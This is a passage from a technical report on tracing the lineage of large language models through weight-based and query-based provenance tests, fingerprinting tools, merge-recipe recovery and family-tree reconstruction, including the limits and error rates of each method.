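| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

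All 69 related pairs gave results like those in the last three rows. The shuffle test can't give a p-value below 0.01 with 99 shuffles, and 10⁻³⁰⁷ is about the smallest number the computer's number format can represent. The p-values for independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

Llemma, a mathematics model, is the hardest of these cases. Its developers started from CodeLlama, which Meta had made from Llama 2. The training after Llama 2 used 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2's own training, but the correspondence between units was still unmistakable.

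The matching test also works on larger models. Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ against Llama 2-70B. Two other models with the same layout, Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, gave 0.57 and 0.54.

Comparing outputs worked much worse. CodeLlama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than Llama 1's or Amber's did, although only CodeLlama descends from Llama 2. Earlier researchers had also found the raw distance between weights unreliable, because it is sometimes larger for related pairs than for unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that shuffling solves this by giving each pair its own baseline.

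As a further check, two models were trained from different starting weights on the same data in different orders. Three weight tests, and a fourth designed for altered models, were run at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027. If the 16 results were independent, at least one that low would turn up by chance about a third of the time.

Finding all 69 of 69 links is less conclusive about how often the test misses a link. If the pairs were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as about 4% at 95% confidence, and it could be higher because all the pairs come from the same 21 models. The developers also had not tried to disguise these models.

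### Models that someone has altered

Anyone can defeat the tests described so far by shuffling a model's hidden units after fine-tuning, which removes the correspondence by position without changing the outputs. Zhu and colleagues disguised Llama 2 by transforming its weights in ways that preserve its outputs. The two matching tests then gave p-values of 0.52 and 0.32 when comparing the disguised copy with the original, showing no sign of a link. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports the same weakness in another method that compares weights position by position, while measures that ignore the order still worked.

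For such cases Zhu and colleagues offer a different test. Each hidden unit has a row in both *G* and *U*, and anyone who reorders the rows of one presumably has to reorder the other in the same way, or the model stops working. The investigator runs the same text through both models and records each unit's gate value and up value. They then match units between the models, once by gate values and once by up values, and measure how well the two matchings agree. Both matchings should recover the same reordering if the models are related, and should agree only by chance if the models are independent.

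This test also works when the layers have different numbers of units. On the disguised Llama 2, it gave a value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, as it did for all 69 related pairs. On the 141 independent pairs, the values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so the result behaves like a p-value.

Nobody has proved that the test's output is a true p-value. Training adjusts a unit's gate and up rows together, so units that do similar jobs in two independent models could in principle match on both. A sample of 141 pairs is too small to show how often that would produce a value as low as one in a million. A very low value is still strong evidence of a link, but an investigator should not quote it as the exact probability of a false alarm.

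To simulate an adversary hiding a model's origin, Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna 1.5 and retrained the small network in each of its 32 blocks from scratch, one at a time, to reproduce the original network's outputs. Every retrained block still matched Llama 2. The largest p-value, about 10⁻²⁶, came from the one block whose new network reproduced those outputs poorly. This is encouraging, but an adversary could retrain many blocks at once or hide the origin in a way nobody has tested.

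Older models such as GPT-2 have no gate table, so the investigator trains a small gated network to imitate the original one and tests the imitation. The p-value was about 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its independently trained predecessor.

### Tracing individual layers

The test for altered models can compare any block in one model with any block in another, so an investigator can use it to find which parts of a model came from another model. Zhu and colleagues call this localized testing.

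Meta said it made the two small Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every block of the small models with every block of the large one, and counted a value below 10⁻⁴ as a match. All 28 blocks of the 3-billion-weight model matched a block of the 8-billion-weight one, in the same order. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the large model had no match, so Meta apparently removed every sixth block, starting with the eleventh. In the first block, the 8,192 hidden units that Meta kept came from all over the original 14,336, not just from the beginning.

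The comparison involved 896 pairs of blocks (32 × 28). If the values behave like p-values, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ would produce about 0.09 false matches on average, so the 28 matches can't be due to chance.

The test matched only 13 of the 16 blocks in the 1-billion-weight model. Blocks 7 to 11 of the small model came from blocks 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 of the large model. If that spacing continued, blocks 12 to 14 came from blocks 24, 27 and 30, and the test missed those matches. The lack of a match is therefore weak evidence that the developer trained a block from scratch.

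Localized tests are also useful for hybrids, where a single result for the whole model would hide differences between its parts. StripedHyena-Nous-7B takes some of its layers from Mistral-7B, and Zhu and colleagues applied the matching test to individual tables of weights from the two models. In the first block, one of the attention tables (which control how the model relates tokens to each other) gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹⁰, while the gate and up tables gave 0.52 and 0.72.

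### Other tests of a common start

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, look for traces of a model's random starting weights in its behaviour. Even an untrained model predicts some tokens more often than others. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With one random seed, the model's most common top prediction was token 23,062. With another, it was token 20,694, which ranked first for up to 10% of the inputs. They attribute this to the model's layers, which push all inputs towards a common direction that depends on the seed.

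Training hides most of this bias but leaves a faint correlation. To detect it, Tong and colleagues feed the same random inputs to both models and pick the output positions that score lowest on average in both. For each position, they calculate the rank correlation between the two models' scores across the inputs. Then they test whether these correlations are higher than those between tables of random numbers.

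In small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, the test linked each model to its own starting weights, with p-values below 0.01. It didn't link models trained from different seeds on the same data in the same order. It also linked CodeLlama to its base model, Llama 2, with a p-value of about 0.002. Unlike the shuffle test's p-values, these are not exact, because the random numbers only approximate a pair of unrelated models.

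Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the two models' tables that hold one row of weights per token. They find the rotation that best aligns the tables and the reordering of columns closest to that rotation. The p-value is *d*! × exp(−*t*²/2), where *d* is the width of the table and *t* measures the agreement between the rotation and the reordering. The factor *d*! accounts for the search over every possible reordering. For a width of 4,096, *t* must exceed about 245 for the formula to give a value below 1, and a perfect correspondence gives a *t* of 4,096.

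This test works on models with different tokenizers and doesn't require running them. Its theory assumes that rotations don't affect the training algorithm, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that this isn't fully true of the widely used AdamW. The shuffle test assumes only that the algorithm treats all units alike, which is an easier condition to meet.

On LeaFBench, a public benchmark of related and unrelated models, Zhang and Goldstein classified every pair correctly. Tong and colleagues' method had a 99.2% chance of ranking a related pair above an unrelated one. Neither group included Zhu and colleagues' tests in its benchmark comparison, so these results don't show which approach misses fewer links. Tong, Wang and colleagues also warned in *SeedPrints* (ICLR 2026) that earlier evaluations of fingerprinting methods had mostly covered fine-tuned models, where detection is considerably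 easier.

All of these methods require the models' internals or at least their raw scores. For models that can only be queried, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) applies the shuffling argument to the order of the training examples instead.

### What a rejection leaves open

If the test rejects independence, the two models almost certainly share some starting weights. The test doesn't show which model derives from the other, because it gives the same result in either order. Their sizes don't show this either, because Meta made small models by cutting down a large one, while SOLAR-10.7B was made by expanding a smaller model.

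The test also rejects independence for sibling models, which derive from the same parent rather than from each other. Zhu and colleagues compared the first blocks of the two small Llama 3.2 models, both of which Meta derived from Llama 3.1-8B, and got a p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁰. That is lower than the p-value for GPT-2 and a model fine-tuned from it. Zhu and colleagues list the failure to distinguish siblings from parent and child as a limitation and leave reconstructing family trees to future work.

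The p-value doesn't indicate how many derivation steps separate two models. Vicuna 1.5 is one step from Llama 2 and Llemma is two, but testing each against Llama 2 gave p-values too small for the computer to represent. Tong and colleagues advise against treating a p-value of 10⁻²⁶⁰ as stronger evidence than one of 10⁻²⁰.

Rejecting independence does not show why the weights correspond. The developer may have had a licence, as Cursor did for Kimi K2.5, or may have downloaded a model without knowing its origin. A shared random seed would also lead to a rejection, so an investigator who alleges copying has to rule that out separately, for example by examining the training code.

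### Why distilled models pass as independent

A student trained from random weights passes as independent even though its weights depend on the teacher's answers. The teacher would have given the same answers with its hidden units in any other order, so the answers contain no information about that order. Training on them therefore can't create the correspondence between hidden units that the test measures, and the p-value behaves as it would for two unrelated models. Running more shuffles or testing more layers would not help detect the dependence.

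Many models described as distilled did inherit weights, though from a model other than the teacher. For example, *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) names Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the source of the weights in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Sometimes the student's weights come from the teacher itself. GPT-2 and distilgpt2 gave about 10⁻⁶³ in the test by Zhu and colleagues, presumably because distilgpt2's developers started from part of GPT-2. Inherited weights probably also explain why Tong and colleagues report near-perfect detection of "distilled" models on LeaFBench.

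Comparing outputs could reveal a teacher's influence, but shared training data can also make outputs similar. Wu and colleagues measured how much the most likely next words overlapped between models. Three pairs that were trained on identical data but shared no weights had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for three pairs of a base model and its fine-tuned derivative. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the averages were 0.35 and 0.33. The samples are tiny, but they show that two models with no shared weights can resemble each other at least as closely as a base model and its derivative.

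## Finding the parent by comparing weight fingerprints

An investigator who suspects a particular base model can test whether the model in question is independent of it. Often there is no suspect, so the investigator has to search a catalogue of possible parents. Comparing billions of weights with every candidate would take too long, so search tools reduce each model to a fingerprint once, store it, and compare the fingerprints. A fingerprint from modelDNA, a free tool released in July 2026, takes up about 1.5 MB.

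Comparing fingerprints is fast, but the result is less certain because it is a similarity score instead of an exact p-value. A score of 0.93 means little until the investigator knows how high unrelated models score. The search can also find only models that have been catalogued. modelDNA's catalogue contains 37 foundation models, so a search for the origin of Packed, in the invented lineage graph, could find Base but not Merged, its immediate parent.

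### What the fingerprints measure

The most direct measurement is the cosine similarity of weights sampled from the same positions in both models. Fine-tuning and quantization change it only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir, who built modelDNA, measured a similarity of 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B and the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. The measurement fails if the models' weight matrices have different shapes or if someone has reordered the hidden units.

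Another measurement compares the spread of the attention weights across layers. The tool calculates the standard deviation of the weights in an attention matrix at each layer, plots these values as a curve from the first layer to the last, and correlates the two models' curves. The curve stays similar through continued pretraining, even when many individual weights have changed, but unrelated models can also have similar curves. In the analysis that introduced the method, correlations were roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs and above 0.9 for derivatives. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found much higher correlations between independent models, with six of 27 pairs above 0.9. The table shows some of the paper's results, including those for a new score based on "spectral energy".

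| Pair | Relationship | Layer spread | Spectral energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B and its Instruct version | Fine-tune | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Llama 2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B | Independent | 0.956 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3 | Independent | 0.952 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B | Independent | 0.492 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B | Two sizes in one series | 0.914 | 0.930 |

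Normalization vectors are short lists of multipliers that rescale the numbers passing between layers. They are small enough for a tool to read in full, and they change little even under heavy training. But the multipliers in a list are often all positive, so even unrelated lists can have high cosine similarity.

The remaining measurements use singular values. A table of weights stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are those amounts. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the singular values, so they can still show a link when position-by-position comparisons fail.

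### Two spectral fingerprints from 2026

Chen and colleagues published their score in August 2026. They calculate √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) for each layer, correlate the results across depth, and average over seven kinds of table. The value for each layer equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is proportional to the weights' standard deviation if the weights in a table average about zero. The new score therefore starts from nearly the same numbers as the layer-spread score, and the differences in the table above presumably come from which weights each score includes and how it combines them.

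The new score is better at recognising models of different sizes from the same series. It had an 85% chance of ranking such a pair above an independent pair, compared with 66% for layer spread. But under Cisco's definition, separately trained sizes are not linked, so this helps to identify a model's developer more than its parent. Both scores ranked every derivative above every same-series pair. Same-series scores can also be fragile. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights, the score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B fell from 0.617 to 0.029, while the scores for derivatives hardly changed.

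Chen and colleagues also score how far the main directions of each table have rotated. The score fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as they increased the fine-tuning data from a tenth of a dataset to all of it, so it gives some idea of how much a derivative has changed. It doesn't identify the cause, though. Converting Qwen2.5-7B to 4-bit weights gave 0.357, close to the 0.401 from the training that turned Qwen2.5-Math-7B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

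He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, published in October, use only the gate tables. They convert each table's largest singular values into shares *pᵢ* = σᵢ/Σσⱼ and calculate

*f* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

The value *f* is roughly the number of directions that matter. Four equal singular values give *f* = 4, and one dominant value gives an *f* close to 1. The program averages *f* within each of eight segments of the model's depth, so a fingerprint is eight numbers. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their fingerprints. The segments adapt to the model's depth, so the method can compare models with different numbers of layers. A version of Mistral-7B with six of its 32 layers removed still scored 0.92 against the original.

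On the first 29 pairs, related pairs, including quantized and pruned models, scored at least 0.91, and unrelated pairs scored at most 0.23. On a larger set of 120 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 found 27 of the 30 related pairs and wrongly matched four of the 90 unrelated ones, a rate of 4.4%. If each fingerprint were eight independent random numbers, a squared correlation above 0.9 would occur about 0.03% of the time. Unrelated models probably match much more often than that because their profiles tend to rise and fall with depth in similar ways.

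At a false-match rate of 4.4%, searching 37 unrelated models would produce between one and two false matches on average. The number of singular values per table also matters. At a false-match rate of 1%, the method found 43% of related pairs with 128 values and 83% with 64. He and colleagues compared these settings on the same 120 pairs, so the 83% figure may be optimistic. They say they have not yet studied accidental matches in large registries.

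Deliberate alteration of the weights can defeat some of these scores while leaving the model usable, so a low score doesn't rule out derivation.

### How modelDNA searches for a parent

Bin Adil and Aamir combine all four kinds of measurement in modelDNA. A search has five steps:

1. **Plan the reading.** The tool reads the file headers, which list each table's size and location, and works out which parts of the files it needs.
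2. **Take the samples.** It downloads 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-weight model instead of about 15 GB. From each table used for the cosine, it takes 32 blocks of 16,384 weights. The positions depend only on the table's role, layer and size, so the tool samples any two models of the same shape in the same places.
3. **Compare.** It compares the fingerprint with those of the 37 foundation models and calculates an average similarity for each kind of measurement.
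4. **Calculate a probability.** It converts the four averages *s*₁ to *s*₄ into *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*s*₁ + … + *b*₄*s*₄. None of *b*₁ to *b*₄ can be negative, so greater similarity never lowers the probability. If the tool can't calculate one of the similarities, it substitutes the average for unrelated models.
5. **Give a verdict.** A probability of at least 0.90 counts as a match. Between 0.50 and 0.90, the tool abstains and calls the evidence suggestive.

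If two matches come from different families, the tool reports a "likely merge". If the two best matches are in the same family and within 0.03 of each other, it reports a tie. This can happen with a fine-tune of Mistral-7B, because versions 0.1 and 0.3 of the base model are closely related.

The benchmark contains 15 models whose publishers had documented their parents. Bin Adil and Aamir set aside SOLAR-10.7B and a copy with tightly packed 4-bit weights because they expected the tool to be unable to identify the parent of either. The tool ranked the true parent first for the other 13 and reported no matches among 107 unrelated pairs. Even if the tool falsely linked 1% of unrelated pairs, a test of 107 would show no false links about a third of the time. The test also used eight candidate parents instead of the full catalogue of 37.

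The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.943. The highest for an unrelated model was 0.660, which falls within the range from 0.50 to 0.90 that Bin Adil and Aamir describe as empty on this benchmark. At least one unrelated pair would therefore have received a "suggestive" verdict, which a reader might take for weak evidence of copying. The probabilities are less reliable than the rankings because Bin Adil and Aamir estimated the formula's coefficients on artificial models.

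The tool also misclassified Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2, as a quantized copy, because the fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that the cosine was still 0.9998. This error would matter under a rule that treats format conversion differently from further training.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's kit does a similar job with a larger catalogue, which held about 150 base models at its release and 184 by August 2026. The kit measures the geometric relationships between the rows of weights for different tokens, the lengths of those rows, the normalization vectors, the total size of the weights in each layer, and the similarity of the weights in corresponding layers. Cisco leaves tokenizers out of the score because so many independent models share them.

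Before using any of these, the kit compares the two models' configuration files. According to Cisco's documentation, if the structures match closely enough, the kit reports a "confirmed match" regardless of the weight score. This is hard to reconcile with Cisco's own definition, which does not count a shared architecture as a link. An independently trained model with an identical configuration could therefore be reported as a derivative. Cisco reports that the kit correctly separated OpenLLaMA from Llama 2, presumably because their configurations differ somewhere. An investigator can avoid the problem by relying on the weight score alone, as Chang and colleagues did in their study, though they caution that this score is neither a calibrated probability nor proof of derivation.

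Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. At a threshold of 0.70, it classified 107 of the 111 correctly, or 96.4%. Help Net Security also reports 98.1% precision and 94.6% recall, which correspond to one false link and three missed links.

Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes in a model's structure. In one example, a developer distilled a 12-layer model into four layers of half the width. In another, a developer rebuilt the vocabulary for a specialist subject before further training. These changes could explain the missed links, but it is not clear how they would produce a false link between unrelated models.

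The 96.4% is probably somewhat too high, because Cisco also used the 111 pairs to decide how much each measurement should count. It also can't be compared directly with modelDNA's perfect score. Cisco's benchmark included models with drastic structural changes, while Bin Adil and Aamir scored SOLAR, one such model, separately.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

A merged model has several parents, and an investigator may want to know how much each contributed. Most merging methods produce something close to a weighted sum of the parents' weights. If the fingerprints are weights sampled from the same fixed positions in each model, the merged model's fingerprint is close to the same weighted sum of its parents' fingerprints, so a program can recover the proportions without downloading the full models.

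Suppose the fingerprints of Base, Med, Code and Merged contain just four weights each.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| Med | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| Code | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.30 | −0.80 |
| Merged | 0.86 | −0.50 | 0.30 | −0.66 |

If Merged = *α* × Med + (1 − *α*) × Code, then Merged − Code = *α* × (Med − Code). The left side is (−0.14, 0, 0, 0.14) and Med − Code is (−0.2, 0, 0, 0.2). Least squares chooses the *α* that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

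*α* = (Merged − Code)·(Med − Code) / |Med − Code|² = 0.056/0.08 = 0.7.

Merged is therefore 70% Med and 30% Code.

This calculation assumes that the proportions add up to one, so the program can subtract one parent from the other and from Merged, which cancels the shared base and leaves only the differences between the parents. Without that constraint, the program would have to estimate two separate numbers from lists that are almost parallel, because Med and Code both consist mostly of Base. Their cosine similarity here is 0.995, and Bin Adil and Aamir report values of 0.99 and above for real merge parents. When the lists are this similar, small errors in the weights can change the unconstrained answer a great deal. If the second weight of Merged were −0.48 instead of −0.50, the constrained answer would still be 70% Med, but an unconstrained fit would give 57.5% Med and 39.7% Code.

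modelDNA can fit a mixture to any model, so it also has to test whether the model is a merge. It calculates the fraction of the best single candidate's error that disappears when it allows a mixture. An exact merge scores close to 1, and a merge that was later fine-tuned scores around 0.4. A sibling that isn't a merge scores around 0.25, so modelDNA reports a merge only when the score is at least 0.30.

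Siblings can produce the same figure. Suppose three developers separately fine-tune Base to make Med, Code and a third model, Chat, and that their changes are at right angles to each other, each with a squared length of 1. Chat is then at a squared distance of 2 from both Med and Code but only 1.5 from their average, because averaging partly cancels Med's and Code's changes and so gives a result closer to Base. The mixture therefore removes 25% of the error, although Chat contains nothing from Med or Code.

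With three siblings as candidates, the reduction would be 33%, enough to count as a merge. Adding Base to the candidates solves this problem, because Base is at a squared distance of 1 from Chat and no mixture that includes Chat's siblings gets closer.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on merges with published recipes. For NeuralPipe-7B, whose developer varied the proportions from layer to layer, the recovered curve for the attention weights correlated at 0.999 with the published one. For Monarch-7B, a mix of three models at 36%, 34% and 30%, they recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. The tool still labeled Monarch "ambiguous" because the mixture removed only 22% of the error. The merging method had randomly discarded some of the parents' changes, and two of the parents were very similar.

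The results also depend on which models are listed as candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch, and the program assigned Monarch 100% when it was a candidate. When the list included only earlier ancestors, the program assigned 44% to one of them. That figure reflects shared ancestry, not a recipe anyone used to build the model.

Stemma, a research prototype, named no false parents in four test merges but found only 79% of the true ones. All the parents it missed were in the two merges made with TIES, a method that discards conflicting parts of the parents' changes.

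### From pairs to family trees

To map a whole repository, a program has to decide which models to connect and which end of each connection is the parent. Weight distance helps with the first decision. Suppose model B is 1 unit from both A and C, and A and C are 1.4 units apart. The shortest tree connects A to B and B to C. But the distances would be the same whether A was the parent of B and B of C, the chain ran the other way, or B was the parent of both A and C.

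MoTHer, the method in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), scores each possible connection between two models by combining the distance between their weights with a guess about which model is the parent. The guess is based on the kurtosis of the weights, a measure of how common extreme values are, which tends to change steadily during training. An algorithm then finds the directed tree with the lowest total score. If the collection contains several families, the method first clusters the models, since it would otherwise join unrelated models into one tree.

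*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposed extending such maps to every public model. Merged models are hard to place on these maps because a tree allows each model only one parent. Also, if a model's real parent is missing from the collection, a program that must connect every model will attach it to its closest relative there instead.

Kurtosis has proved an unreliable way to tell which of two related models is the parent. *Witness Overlap* retested MoTHer, which uses this approach, on 176 language models in 16 families. MoTHer's kurtosis rule correctly identified the parent in 74.4% of parent–child pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The full method found the original base model in only three of the 16 families.

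*Witness Overlap* proposes using a third member of the family to determine which of two models is the parent. In the table of four weights, Code can help decide between Base and Med. Starting from Base, the change to Med is (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the change to Code is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). These are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Starting from Med, the changes to Base and Code have a cosine of 0.71, because both undo Med's fine-tuning. The method chooses the starting point with the lower cosine, so it correctly identifies Base as the parent.

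Across the 176 models, the cosine averaged 0.02 when measured from the parent and 0.55 when measured from the child. The rule identified the right parent in 95.3% of decisions when it used a single third model, and in 99.4% when it averaged over all available third models. The correct answers came from records declared on Hugging Face, so any mistakes in those records would affect these percentages.

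The rule can fail if the child changed much less than the third model did, or if both changed in similar ways. It also gets parent and child backwards if the third model descends from the child. Suppose someone fine-tunes Med to make Clinic, and the changes are at right angles to those that turned Base into Med. The routes from Base to Med and to Clinic overlap, while the routes from Med to Base and to Clinic don't. The rule would therefore pick Med as the parent of Base, because in effect it finds the model in the middle. This problem doesn't arise in families made up of a base model and its direct descendants, as most of the test families were.

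The rule also assumes that the investigator already knows the two models are parent and child. Telling parent-child pairs from siblings is harder, and a version of the method that used one additional model did so with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%.

Some changes leave clearer evidence of which model is the parent because nobody can undo them. For example, a developer can't recover the original weights from a quantized copy. Stemma correctly identified the parent in all seven of its test pairs that involved quantization, pruning or an extended vocabulary. It abstained on ordinary fine-tunes.

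*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers the direction of descent using only the probabilities that each model assigns to chosen text, not the weights. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's training examples, and later descendants tend to keep the increase. If each fine-tuning step used a different task, a model should therefore have improved on exactly one task compared with its true parent.

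For each possible parent, the program measures the change in average log-probability on every task. The score is the largest increase minus either the second-largest increase or the size of the largest decrease, whichever is greater. If a model gained 0.5 on mathematics relative to a candidate and did not change on other tasks, the score would be 0.5. If it gained 0.5 on mathematics and 0.4 on translation, the score would be 0.1, and the candidate would probably be a grandparent. The program then finds the tree with the highest total score.

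Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small trees of models to test this. The method identified 74% of parents with the actual training examples and 56% with other examples from the same tasks. Assuming that every model came directly from the base would have identified 32%. The researchers specified which model was the base and which tasks the developers had used, and every model in each tree was available. The method also doesn't handle merges. When they instead built trees from the distances between weights, they recovered every connection, though not its direction.

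## Testing a model that can only be queried

When a model's weights are unavailable, as with Composer 2, an investigator can still prompt the model and compare its replies with those of a candidate parent.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. When given a hidden instruction of the kind a reseller might add, every substitute model in the study identified itself as the model it was replacing.

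Token counts are a little more informative. Many interfaces report each prompt's token count because customers pay by the token. If two models share a tokenizer, their counts for a series of texts should be equal or differ by a constant, which is the length of any hidden instructions. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, measured how often this held across 30 texts and chose a threshold that perfectly separated 12 pairs of models. Rate limits, access rules and missing counts made six of 12 new pairs unusable, and the threshold recognised only two of the four usable pairs from the same product family. Chen recorded the unusable pairs as "uninformative" rather than dissimilar. Investigators should do the same, because otherwise a provider could look innocent by refusing to answer.

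### Measuring agreement against unrelated models

The test in Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compares the first token that each model produces after a random unfinished sentence. The sentences have no obvious continuation, since nearly all models would complete an obvious one alike. A derivative usually agrees with its parent more often than with other models, but no fixed level of agreement indicates descent. The level depends on the prompts and on how heavily the developer trained the derivative. The test therefore also uses control models, which the investigator knows are not ancestors of the suspect:

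1. Send the same prompts to the suspect, the candidate parent and the controls.
2. Calculate how often the suspect's token matches the candidate's, and how often it matches each control's.
3. For each control, test whether the candidate's share is higher by more than chance would explain.
4. Report a link only if the candidate beats every control, after a correction for the number of tests.

Suppose a suspect agrees with Base on 53% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 50%. The standard test for two proportions gives

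*z* = (0.53 − 0.50)/√(2 × 0.515 × 0.485/1,000) ≈ 1.34,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, so the investigator reports no link. With 3,000 prompts and the same percentages, *z* is 2.33 and the p-value is about 0.01, which is low enough.

With more prompts, a test can detect smaller differences in agreement, including differences unrelated to descent. Nikolić and colleagues saw this in two benchmarks, which together contain over 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. Benchmark A covers 10 base models, each with 1 to 4 billion weights, and their derivatives. Benchmark B covers 57 smaller and more varied base models.

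| Prompts per model | Precision, A | Recall, A | Precision, B | Recall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. More prompts would not have raised recall much, because the true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases in A and 89% in B. When the investigator already suspected one particular parent, precision was close to 100%. Using 500 prompts on which the known models disagree gave about the same accuracy as using 3,000 random ones.

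The choice of controls mattered more. With four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on Benchmark A and below 10% on Benchmark B. Benchmark B includes specialised models, and two unrelated programming models will look related if all the controls are general-purpose. A control that descends from the candidate causes the opposite error, because it raises the baseline and hides real links.

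The 5% error limit in this test applies only to the conclusion that the suspect agrees with the candidate more than with the controls. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they can't derive an error limit for the further conclusion that the suspect descends from the candidate. Distillation or shared training data could also produce the extra agreement.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, by Kuditipudi and colleagues, reports that pythia-1.4b, from the openly documented Pythia family, agreed with one of its own fine-tunes on 77.1% of prompts. It agreed with a model trained separately on a deduplicated version of the same data on 79.8%. None of Benchmark A's ten controls exceeded 64.5%, so the test would have linked the two separately trained models with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The prompts came from the training data, which probably raised the agreement.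 Even so, an investigator who doesn't know what a suspect model was trained on can't be sure they have a control that would prevent this mistake.

The test's accuracy has varied widely in other studies. It was the highly accurate screening test in *Witness Overlap*. But *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) ran it on 770 pairs and sent each model prompts in the format its documentation recommends, which was raw text for some and a chat template for others. At a false-link rate of 1%, the test found only 19% of related pairs. It had a 56% chance of ranking a related pair above an unrelated one, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 98.8% when every model received raw text. A commercial chat service normally adds a template that the investigator can't remove, so the low figures may be closer to what an outsider can expect.

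Zhang and colleagues propose comparing answers to multiple-choice questions, which depend less on format. Their tool shares its name with the prototype that compares weights, but works differently. For each candidate parent, Zhang's tool picks 40 questions that the candidate answers wrongly but firmly, even when the options are reordered, and that an unrelated model seldom answers the same way. A descendant of Qwen-2.5-7B matched its parent on 39 of 40 such questions, and an unrelated Qwen model matched it on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the scores were 32 and 21.

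This method found 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false-link rate. The benchmark had 672 unrelated pairs, so the 1% rate is based on about seven errors. A developer who knew the questions came from a public exam set could also retrain a model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing enforcement on the score alone.

None of these comparisons shows which model is the parent, since A agrees with B exactly as often as B agrees with A.

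### Returning a set of possible ancestors

The method in Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, returns a set of candidates, so that it can include both parents of a merged model, or a parent and a grandparent:

1. For each prompt, give a candidate a distance of 0 if its next token matches the suspect's and 1 if it doesn't.
2. Find the candidate whose average distance is furthest below the average for all remaining candidates, measured in standard errors.
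3. Shuffle the distances among the candidates, separately for each prompt, and repeat step 2 on the shuffled data. Do this many times.
4. If at most 5% of the shuffles give a result as extreme as the real one, move that candidate into the set and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The theorem states that, as the number of prompts grows, the set contains every true ancestor with at least 95% probability. This bound limits missed links but not false ones. A set of all the candidates would also meet it, so the result is useful only if the sets are small.

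The theorem requires that the prompts be independent of one another. It also requires that two equally distant candidates not always give identical answers, which rules out listing the same parent twice under different names. A bigger restriction is that the proof defines the "true" ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect. If Packed, from the invented lineage graph, agrees with Merged more than with Base, the guarantee covers Merged but not Base. Qiu and colleagues found that similarity falls with each generation, so a parent and a grandparent will rarely be equally close. And if the list contains no real ancestor, the closest unrelated candidate still counts as a "true" one.

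The stopping rule also assumes that unrelated models are all equally distant from the suspect, but real models vary. In the Pythia example, the ten controls' agreement with pythia-1.4b ranged from 49% to 65%. With 100,000 prompts, the number used in the main experiments, a difference of one percentage point is about six standard errors, so the procedure will probably keep adding unrelated models to the set.

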